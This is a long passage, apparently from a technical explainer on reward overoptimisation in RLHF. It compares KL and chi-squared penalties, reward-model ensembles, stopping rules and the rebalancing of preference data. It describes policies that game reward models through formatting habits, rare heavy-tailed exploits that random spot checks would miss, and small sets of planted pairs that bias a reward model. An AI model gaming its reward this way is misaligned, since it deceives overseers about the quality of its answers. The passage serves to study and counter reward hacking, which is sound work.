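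These teams still use some limits. In long agent runs, the policy being updated can drift from the slightly older copy that generated the answers, and training becomes unstable. In TMax, this instability did not appear below five turns and increased beyond ten. Newer methods ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. This keeps each update reliable but doesn't limit how far the policy moves over a whole run, so it can't replace a penalty against the reference model.

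Dropping the KL penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation. This reasoning doesn't apply when a reward model scores them. For example, in Feng and colleagues' run with a coefficient of 0.0001, which is close to no penalty, the policy stopped using the answer format that one group of prompts required.

Reinforcement learning also seems to keep a policy fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that when many solutions earn high reward, training on the policy's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the starting policy. This helps the policy keep its old skills, but it does little to prevent format bias, because a formatting habit can also raise reward with a small KL divergence.

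### Does the penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty improves the policy or only slows its movement away from the initial policy. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several penalty coefficients, and compared gold rewards at equal KL. If the penalty improved the policy, runs with a larger coefficient should have had higher gold rewards at the same KL.

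"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the penalty coefficient. A larger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much like stopping the run early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model. The penalty therefore makes the policy more efficient at gaining proxy reward for a given divergence, and a point earned with a code block counts the same as one earned with a correct answer.

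The result comes from a single setup, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed, but couldn't explain, that PPO's own limit on the size of each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty. So the experiment provides moderate evidence that the penalty doesn't produce a better policy, but little evidence about whether it is useful as a safeguard.

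Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model can also extend a run. Gao and colleagues estimated from their fitted curve that splitting a run into k equal stretches, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log k to the gold reward, where d is the square root of the final KL. This assumes that the distances add up and that the curve's constants stay the same across stretches. In their interpretation, retraining fixes errors on unfamiliar text but doesn't recover what the policy loses by optimizing for features that merely accompany good answers.

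Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during each such run. In roughly two thirds of comparisons between summaries, raters preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with a fixed reward model. But continuous labelling made quality control harder, which is partly why the team didn't notice that raters were rewarding copied sentences.

### When errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows mathematically that, for some reward models, no KL limit is tight enough to rule out exploitation. The paper splits the proxy reward into true quality plus an error and considers how often the error is extremely large when the reference model writes the answers. The error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, and heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any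 exponential.

Suppose the reward model's error has a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ probability of exceeding t. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that raises this to once in a thousand gains at least 1 point of average reward, since 1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1. Its KL divergence is about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) − 0.001, or 0.013 nats. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in a million answers gains the same point with a KL divergence of only about 0.00003 nats. By going further into the tail, a policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence.

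The trick fails when the error has a light tail. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), gaining 1 point this way takes about 1 nat of KL divergence for any large t.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the argument applies to language models, since writing a token only adds it to the text and the score depends only on the finished answer. When errors give the reward a heavy tail and true quality has a light one, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, while their quality is no better than its own. These policies hack so rarely that a developer reading random answers would probably notice nothing odd. Logging the top percentiles of the score would be more likely to reveal them.

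Under the opposite theorem, if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks. A fixed bonus for code blocks meets the light-tail condition because it never exceeds 0.85 points. In that idealised case, the policy uses code blocks everywhere and its true quality still improves.

The weak point is the assumption that error is independent of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and only mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, are scored with error, which has standard deviation 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all of the highest scores belong to mediocre answers, because only their scores can be raised by error. The paper gives 0 as the limiting average quality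 of the highest-scoring answers. The correct limit is 1, but the average stays bounded either way. Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

Two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have been tested for heavy tails. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which means light tails, but the larger model's result on random tokens was ambiguous.

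They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the average answer, but its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. Using it in 1% of answers would raise the average score by 0.026 points and add 13.35 nats of KL divergence, so a KL penalty easily prevents such an exploit.

The tests covered a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that its errors are light-tailed. The later gibberish attack by Zhang, Huo and colleagues found far higher scores. If that text has the same surprisal under the reference model as the sequence in the earlier search, about 10 nats per token, then 2,048 tokens of it would add about 20,000 nats of KL divergence, so a penalty would stop this attack too. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore best regarded as a proven possibility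 that nobody has shown to occur in ordinary RLHF. Bounding the reward rules it out, as a later section explains.

### Chi-squared penalties

Some researchers propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1]

The average is again over the policy's answers. If the policy always uses a code block and the reference model uses one 5% of the time, the KL is 3.0 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 19. The difference between the two measures is much larger for rare text. In the heavy-tail example, using a one-in-a-billion error once in a thousand answers gives a KL of only 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

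Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this penalty. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation, ρ, over the reference model's answers. If we rescale both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus an error with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), changing the policy can raise the average error by at most this standard deviation times √χ². Subtracting the worst case gives

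true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

If ρ is 0.8, a policy that always uses a code block needs a proxy gain of more than 0.6 × √19, or 2.6 standard deviations, before the formula guarantees any true gain. The bound also suggests a penalty coefficient, λ, equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the reward, which penalizes the policy more when the reward model is less accurate. A developer could estimate ρ by having people or a stronger model score a few hundred of the reference model's answers.

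In one RLHF experiment, researchers used a large reward model to supply the true reward and a smaller one to supply the proxy. They ran five random seeds for each setting and reported the best coefficient for each penalty.

| | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

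Using a penalty made a difference of more than 7 points, while the choice of penalty mattered by only 0.13, less than the spread between the KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients, which may be its bigger practical advantage. Their clearest gains came from other tasks, such as a simulation of diabetes treatment, where they penalised unusual situations as well as unusual actions. For single answers in a chat, penalising situations is equivalent to penalising actions. The table has no row for early stopping, so it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues.

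*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty alone is too weak when training on a fixed set of preference pairs. A reward model learns little about answers that are rare in its data, so its scores for them are little better than guesses. If rewards range from 0 to R, the optimum under KL can multiply an answer's probability by about e^(R/β). Adding a chi-squared penalty to KL limits this factor to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are 22,026 and 11. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref, and adds a step that clips extreme values.

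An example with four possible answers illustrates the difference. The reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives two rare answers 5% of the time each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The fourth answer, also worth 0, makes up the remaining 40%. Neither rare answer appears in the preference data, so the reward model's scores for them are guesses, and it wrongly ranks the worthless one highest. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum gives that answer 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03. The mixed penalty limits that answer to 26% and has an average true reward of 0.36, better than the reference model's 0.30.

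Increasing β to 0.5 would raise the KL policy to 0.33, so choosing β carefully closes most of the gap in this small case. Huang and colleagues show that the gap widens as the rare answers become rarer and the dataset grows, and that in a more elaborate version no value of β makes the KL penalty work well. They also concede that it is unclear how to find the best β for their own method from data.

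For the 0.85-point bonus, the mixed penalty allows far fewer code blocks than KL at the same β:

| β | Share with a code block, KL | Share with a code block, mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 10% |

The mixed penalty restrains good changes just as firmly as bad ones. In the earlier example, a correct solution scores 1 point more, and the reference model finds it in 1 of 100 attempts. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that solution 99.6% of the time under the KL penalty but only 9% of the time under the mixed penalty. The chi-squared term more strongly restrains anything the reference model rarely produces, whether gibberish or a correct proof, and it has the least effect on formatting habits that are already common.

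It may also be hard to measure. A policy at 10 nats of KL typically gives its answers about e^10, or 22,000, times the probability they had under the reference model, and long answers can have much larger ratios. An average of these ratios depends heavily on a few samples, which is presumably why implementations clip them or use tiny coefficients. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) is part of continuing work on the underlying idea. It builds on Laidlaw and colleagues' definition and optimises for the worst case that fits the assumptions.

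### Choosing β and a stopping point

Doubling every reward model score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL coefficient β, so the first step is to put the scores on a common scale, as OpenAI's early code did. Otherwise, a value of β copied from another project is arbitrary.

Next, the developer can use matched pairs to measure the bonus b for each common pattern, and count the share p₀ of reference answers that contain it. To keep the optimal share at p, the coefficient must be

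β = b / ln[(p/(1 − p)) / (p₀/(1 − p₀))]

With a reward bonus of 0.85 for code blocks and a starting share of 5%, limiting them to 20% of answers takes a β of 0.55, and limiting them to 10% takes 1.14. But at 1.14, the correct solution from the earlier example would rise only from 1% to 2.4% of answers, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the habit would also block most of the learning. A tight KL limit may even shift learning towards simple features, as Rafailov and colleagues found for length in DPO. If the required β is far too high for useful learning, the developer should correct the reward model or the data instead of relying on the penalty.

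A small fixed β, such as 0.05 on rescaled scores, is a reasonable safeguard against gibberish. Its exact value matters less than the choice of checkpoint. Testing five values of β takes five runs, but one run with a small β passes through a range of KL divergences, and Gao and colleagues' result suggests that its checkpoints are about as good as those at the same KL from runs with larger penalties. That result may depend on the setup, so one extra run with β three times as large is worthwhile, comparing gold rewards at equal KL rather than at equal numbers of steps. An adaptive coefficient is useful for comparisons that need several runs to end at the same KL.

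A workable procedure for stopping has four parts:

1. Save checkpoints at even steps of √KL, for example at 1, 4, 9 and 16 nats, because the gold reward changes more evenly on that scale.
2. Have people, or a judge already tested for format bias, compare each checkpoint with the reference model on the same few hundred prompts. With 400 comparisons the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 2-point difference between checkpoints means nothing.
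3. Before the run, set a limit for each formatting pattern and each type of prompt, such as code blocks in at most 2% of answers about tax, cooking or travel.
4. Stop when the win rate has failed to improve at two checkpoints in a row or a pattern exceeds its limit, and keep the best checkpoint from before that point.

Formatting needs a separate limit because an ordinary habit may never lower the gold reward. The check should also run automatically and pause training. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while their reversed reward trained the model to write explicit text, and they noticed only after the run had finished.

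## Combining several reward models

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. Developers can try to reduce those mistakes by training several reward models and combining their scores into one. Such an ensemble works well against mistakes that only one or two of the models make, but does little when all of them make the same mistake on an answer. The models usually share any format bias learned from preference data.

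### What each rule does with a code-block bonus

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- Mean: the average of the members' scores.
- Worst case: the lowest of the members' scores.
- Variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ is a coefficient that the developer chooses.

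Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also tried the median and the mean minus the standard deviation.

Suppose an ensemble has five members that give identical scores except when a response contains a code block. Some of them then add the 0.85-point bonus from the earlier example, and the others add nothing. The table shows the bonus in the combined score, with λ set to 0.5.

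| Rule | One member has the bonus | Four members have it | All five have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Median | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

When only one of the five members gives code blocks the bonus, even taking the mean helps a lot. If the reference model uses a code block in 5% of its answers and β is 0.1, the optimal policy uses one in 22% of answers, compared with 99.6% under the biased member alone. When all five members have the bonus, every combination rule keeps the full 0.85 points, and the share returns to 99.6%.

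The variance penalty is weak against small errors because variance grows with the square of the error. With five members and a λ of 0.5, a bonus in one member raises the combined score if it is smaller than 2.5 points. The right λ therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness. If one member wrongly subtracts 0.5 points for every code block, the whole ensemble does too, even when the user has asked for code.

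The median and the worst case also need scores with a common zero. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't set one, so two members can rank the answers to a prompt identically while one scores them all 3 points lower. The worst-case rule would then always use the lower-scoring member. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

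### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold model and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed only the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped, because human raters often disagree.

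Ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than the average single member with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones, in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the members' scores did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

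These results are weak evidence about format bias, because the label errors were random. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random moves every win rate towards 50%. If answers with code blocks won 70% of comparisons before the flips, they would win 60% afterwards, and the bonus would fall from 0.85 to 0.41. Raters who like code blocks would instead raise the win rate of answers that contain them. The experiment had no such raters, and it counted any formatting preference of the gold model as true quality.

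Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, a chat assistant and summaries of Reddit posts. To test whether the reward models in an ensemble should differ before fine-tuning, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

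The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on the assistant data averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit summaries, five such members produced a 90% win rate against the fine-tuned model, compared with 87.3% for five members that shared a pretraining seed and an average of 85.3% for single reward models. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may have had some of the same biases. PaLM 2, a second judge that was not trained on that data, also ranked the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation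 in the reinforcement learning runs.

### Habits that survived in the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits in policies trained with the mean of five members that had different pretraining seeds. They found several:

- About half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the post.
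- On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

Checking only the preference data can miss a bias toward lists, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The correlation leakage that Moya and colleagues describe could explain why the reward models favored lists anyway. Only three of the five ensemble members produced policies that used lists in about half of their answers, but the policy trained on the ensemble's mean score still did the same. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted only the mean here, so the worst-case rule might have reduced the use of lists more.

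Combining reward models trained with different seeds or samples does little to correct a bias toward a common feature such as code blocks. If 2,000 preference pairs compare an answer with a code block to one without, the estimated bonus of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.05. Nearly all members trained on separate samples of that size would have a bonus between 0.75 and 0.95, and members trained on the same pairs should differ even less. With only 20 such pairs, the standard error is about 0.5, and averaging several members would remove much of the error. Ensembles are therefore better at correcting mistakes about rare features than at correcting a preference found throughout the dataset.

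Another reason, according to Eisenstein and colleagues, is that training can move the policy far from the answers in the preference data, where all the reward models in the ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### What followed

Later experiments have been less favourable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a variant of GRPO and tested a three-member ensemble with a penalty for disagreement between members. The table gives the policies' win rates in percent against reference answers, according to a gold model.

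| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

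The ensemble did worse than a single reward model on all four summarization runs. It did better on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, but only because the single reward model made the policy worse while the ensemble left it about the same. The ensemble's members were smaller than the single model, to keep the total size comparable. Their smaller size doesn't explain the worst result, since three full-size members gave 5.9% with Pythia 1B. Several of the ensemble results come from one run each, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

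Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one reward model. It calculates the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move an answer to the other side of its group's average and so reverse its GRPO update. If a small change is enough, the method reduces or even reverses the answer's weight in the update. With Pythia 1B, this raised the win rate to 60.0% with almost no extra computation. The method targets uncertain scores, so it may miss a bonus that the reward model has learned firmly.

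### The effective number of members

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble gains when its members make similar mistakes. Each member's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. If there are J members, each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then the error of the mean score has variance

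σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

With J independent members the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

The effective number for five members is 5/4.2, or about 1.2, when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 5/1.8, or about 2.8, when the correlation is 0.2. Each added member helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. The table sets σ² to 1. Its last column shows disagreement, the average variance of the five scores for the same answer.

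| Error correlation | Effective number of five members | Limit with unlimited members | Error variance of the mean score | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the score exceeds true quality when the highest-scoring of n answers is chosen. If the errors have light tails, the excess is at most √(2v · log n) on average, where v is the error variance of the reward models' mean score. For n = 32, the bound is 2.63 with a single reward model. Using five lowers it by 8%, to 2.41, if their correlation is 0.8, and by 40%, to 1.58, if it is 0.2.

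### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

In every row of the table, the last two columns add up to 1. Any error that doesn't appear as disagreement remains in the mean score. For a given level of member accuracy, the ensemble is therefore worse when its members agree more closely. Five reward models may give nearly the same score only because they have the same biases, so their agreement doesn't show that the score is right.

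You can't tell from the scores alone whether the members of an ensemble are right or share an error. Suppose all five members give an answer 2.85 points with a code block and 2.00 without. The block may really be worth 0.85 points to users, or it may be worth nothing and every member overrates it by 0.85. The scores are the same in both cases, so every average, variance or correlation calculated from them is too. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that any quantity that varies between answers can be moved from the true quality to the shared error without changing any score.

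*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching conclusion about training. As an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy converges to the one optimal for the biased average reward. It converges to the policy that the gold reward would produce only if the ensemble's members are unbiased.

Detecting an error that all the reward models share requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, such as human judgements, a program that checks answers, or a separate judge. For code blocks, people can compare pairs of answers that differ only in the block and say whether it makes the answer better. If they have no preference but all five reward models score the version with the block 0.85 points higher, the shared error is 0.85 points.

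The outside measure has its own errors, and with only one such measure, they can't be distinguished from an error that all the members share. If a judge underrates code blocks, every member will seem to overvalue them. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of the mean score was 0.625, but the estimate from one noisy judge was between 0.87 and 1.63, depending on the noise.

Two outside measures with independent errors solve this problem. The developer calculates the members' errors against each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. The noise cancels, and in the simulation the estimates stayed within 0.004 of the truth. Independent errors are hard to get in practice, though. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families on open-ended prompts and found a correlation of −0.21 between the models' scores, so the models ranked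 the answers differently. A program and a human rater are more likely to make unrelated mistakes than two language models are.

### Audits with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also audited five public reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A sixth, based on Llama, served as the outside measure. An ensemble of four models from all three audited families had an effective number of models of only about 1.5.

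The estimated effective number of members is less certain than it looks because it relies on a single outside judge. For example, five members with an error correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones. If the judge's own errors are independent of theirs and as large as a single member's, the estimate will be only (1 + 1)/(0.36 + 1), or about 1.5. If the judge shares some of the members' biases, the estimate will be too high.

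In the same audit, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and the ensemble picked one. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the average overestimate of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62, so much of the benefit came from more accurate scores rather than better choices. A second small language model showed a similar pattern.

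A second audit avoided noisy judges by using GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 ensembles of the five models on 120 problems. With 32 answers to choose from, the mean of all five picked a correct one for 10.0% of problems. The worst-case rule and a disagreement penalty each reached 10.8%, a difference well within chance. Using five members instead of one raised the share of correct choices by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

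The generator in this audit got only 3% of its attempts right, and nobody measured formatting, so the exact figures won't apply to other runs. But Eisenstein and colleagues also found only small differences between rules for combining scores, with the mean usually performing best or nearly best. The advantage that Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules seems to depend on the set-up. Developers have more reason to work on choosing ensemble members that differ from one another than on choosing a rule.

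### Merging the members into one model

An ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every answer, and several methods reduce this computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network and reports less overoptimisation than with a single reward model. But all three layers use the same internal features, so they can differ only a little in how they score formatting.

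Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, average the weights of several reward models instead of their scores. They fine-tune the models from one pretrained model, with different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders, and sometimes from different checkpoints of the supervised fine-tuning run. Averaging the weights gives a single reward model of the usual size, so scoring takes no more compute than with one model, though training takes as much as for an ordinary ensemble.

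Averaging the weights of neural networks trained from scratch usually fails. It works here because models fine-tuned from the same starting point stay close enough together that the averaged model is at least as accurate as its members are on average. Models with different pretraining can't be merged this way, even though Eisenstein and colleagues found that this was the most useful kind of variety.

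Ramé and colleagues merged several reward models into one. On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the merged model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The control reward, a separate measure of quality, still collapsed eventually, but the more models they merged, up to ten, the later it collapsed and the higher it rose first.

They also argue that weight averaging handles wrong labels better than score averaging does. Each run memorises mislabelled pairs in its own way, and averaging the weights weakens what only one run has learned while keeping what all runs share. This helps against random errors, but all runs learn a format bias, so averaging should keep it. For reward models that are linear in their features, averaging the weights is identical to averaging the scores, so five models that each give a formatting bonus of 0.85 merge into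 one with the same bonus.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, create the variety inside one model. They copy some of its internal layers, the feed-forward layers, into eight "experts". One expert processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. A router picks two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these supply the remaining 0.25. After training on preference pairs, the method merges the experts back into a single set of layers, using weights tuned on 1,000 pairs. Fu and Xue measured the costs for a model with 1.1 billion parameters:

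| | Training time | Time to score 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 1.0 hours | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| UMM-RM | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

The evidence that UMM-RM gives better policies is modest. With six experts per token, its policy won 22.0% of comparisons against a policy trained with the mean of an ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With four experts, it lost more often than it won. The gold reward still fell after its peak, though less than with an ordinary reward model. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so its scores would not have revealed any bias that came from the data. The ordinary reward model was a weak baseline, since it did worse than guessing on one of the test sets, agreeing with the labels only 44.6% of the time.

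### Making the members differ on formatting

An ensemble reduces a format bias only if its members disagree about the format. Developers can try three things, which work best together.

Reward models built on different base models are the easiest to obtain, because many are public. Combining them reduces some formatting biases more than others. The models tested in *From Lists to Emojis* disagreed about emojis, so averaging their scores would partly cancel those biases. But nearly all of them favoured bold text, so averaging would leave most of that bias in place.

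Training the reward models on different preference data can help if the labels come from different kinds of judgement. Votes on Stack Exchange, ratings by hired experts and the results of running code are unlikely to favor code blocks to the same degree. Splitting one dataset into five parts doesn't create this variety, because answers with code blocks win about 70% of the comparisons in every part. Coste and colleagues also trained every model in the ensemble on the full dataset because smaller training sets gave worse reward models.

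The most direct method is to train at least one of the reward models on format-balanced pairs, in which answers with a code block win half of the comparisons against answers without one. In the simplified reward model, a 50% win rate gives code blocks no bonus. The next section explains how to build such data.

With one balanced member and four biased ones, the mean still gives a bonus of 0.68. The worst-case rule removes the bonus completely if the members agree about everything else, but real members don't. If their scores also contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the balanced member often doesn't give the lowest score, and the rule leaves a bonus of about 0.47.

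The combined score works like any other reward model's score, so the developer can run the matched-pair test on it, as well as on each member, before training starts. If every member favours the pattern, changing the rule for combining scores won't help. If only the balanced member doesn't favour it, the developer can leave that member out of the reward and use it to score saved checkpoints. If scores from the four biased members keep rising across checkpoints but the balanced member's score doesn't, the gains probably come from formatting.

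If the balanced member judges content as well as the others, there is little reason to keep the four biased members in the reward. Training every member on balanced pairs would remove the shared bonus, and averaging could then reduce the remaining errors.

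## Filtering and rebalancing the preference data

A reward model learns a formatting bonus from preference pairs in which only one answer has the format, so developers can change those pairs before training. Deleting every formatted answer removes most of the measured bias but wastes a lot of data. Balancing the pairs wastes much less, but it can turn the bonus into a penalty.

### How strongly the labels favour formatting

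Zhang and colleagues counted formatting patterns in four preference datasets. Human voters labelled the LMSYS Arena comparisons, GPT-4 labelled AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, and the RLHFlow labels come from several sources. The table shows the percentage of preferred and rejected answers that contain each pattern. The last column gives an estimate of how often an answer with the pattern beats one without it.

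| Dataset and pattern | Preferred | Rejected | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, bold | 7.61 | 4.54 | 63 |
| Arena, lists | 38.84 | 31.67 | 58 |
| AlpacaEval, bold | 42.76 | 16.78 | 79 |
| AlpacaEval, lists | 61.73 | 49.96 | 62 |
| UltraFeedback, bold | 3.15 | 2.62 | 55 |
| UltraFeedback, lists | 34.52 | 27.88 | 58 |
| RLHFlow, bold | 2.40 | 1.74 | 58 |
| RLHFlow, lists | 14.99 | 10.77 | 59 |

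The estimates assume that the two answers in a pair use the pattern independently. But when a prompt calls for a list, both answers often include one. Fewer pairs therefore differ in their use of the pattern than the estimates assume, so the true win rates are further from 50% than estimated.

GPT-4 seems to favour bold text more than human voters do, but some of that gap may come from which models use bold, because AlpacaEval always compares a model's answer with one from GPT-4.

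UltraFeedback also used GPT-4, yet its labels favour bold only slightly. GPT-4 rated each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the average rating decided the label. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these specific questions leave less room for formatting to affect the ratings. Developers collecting new labels could easily copy this approach, but it doesn't seem to help much with lists. Answers with lists still win an estimated 58% of the time.

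### A few hundred biased pairs

To find out how little biased data it takes to bias a reward model, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs whose ratings differed by more than one point. They deleted the samples that contained the patterns under study. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in whether they contained a pattern, always labelling the one with the pattern as preferred, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. The table gives the model's win rates, in percent, in the matched-pair test.

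| Biased pairs added | Bold, after adding bold pairs | Lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5 |

Adding 0.7% means adding at most about 500 pairs. For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14%, or about 100 pairs. When the researchers added equal numbers of bold and list pairs, the preference for bold dominated, so they used twice as many list pairs in the mixture for their later policy experiments.

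These pairs are unusually effective training data for a formatting bias. Both responses in a pair have the same content, so only the formatting can explain the label, and the label always favors the same format. The rest of the data contains no counterexamples because the researchers had deleted them. In the simplified reward model from the first section, the loss on such pairs keeps falling as the bonus increases, so the bonus grows until training ends.

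The test therefore shows how easily a bias enters a dataset that has no other evidence about the pattern. The same 500 pairs would have less effect on a dataset with plenty of such evidence. If 5,000 other pairs differed in the pattern and split evenly, 500 biased ones would raise the overall win rate to only 54.5%, for a bonus of 0.18 points. Deleting all formatted answers removes these evenly split pairs too, so a few hundred biased pairs in a later batch of labels can bring the bias back.

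### Deleting every formatted answer

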